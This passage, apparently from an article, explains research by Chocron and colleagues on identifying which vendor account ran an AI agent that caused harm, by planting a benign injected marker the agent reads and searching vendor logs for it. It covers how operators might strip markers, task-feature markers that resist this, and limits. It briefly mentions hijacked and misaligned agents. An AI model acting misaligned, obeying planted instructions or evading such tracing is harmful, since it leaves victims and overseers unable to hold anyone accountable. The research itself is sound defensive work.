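None of these legal claims helps a victim who doesn't know whom to sue. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a badly configured price-tracking agent that floods another company's service with requests. The victim can see the traffic but not which company's model produced it or which customer account the agent was using. The model's vendor has those details in its logs but can't tell which of its many sessions sent the requests. In the Hugging Face case, the connection emerged only when findings from the victim's investigation were combined with those from OpenAI's separate one.

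The proposed solution resembles a harmless prompt injection. An authorised investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive marker in something the agent will read, such as an invented reference number in a support message. The investigator then gives the vendor the marker and a narrow time window, and the vendor identifies the account by searching its logs for a session that contains the marker.

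A dishonest operator could filter out odd reference numbers before they reached the model. To guard against this, the researchers build the marker from features the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call, so that removing them would make the agent worse at its job. In their tests, simple markers found the right session almost every time when nobody tried to evade them, and the markers built from task features still worked when someone did.

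The method works only if the agent is still active and will read the investigator's text, so it can't trace one that has already finished. It also needs a cooperative vendor that keeps logs, which excludes agents running on their operators' own machines.

It doesn't identify the cause of the behaviour either. Chocron and colleagues group hijacked and misaligned agents together, as unintentional harm by an honest operator, because the victim's first step is the same for both. But the session it finds can be a good place to start. The vendor's log contains what the model received and wrote, so it should include a planted instruction unless the operator's software removed or rewrote that instruction first. The vendor can't see the agent's tools or the rest of its software, so an investigator would have to get those from the operator before attempting a faithful rerun.
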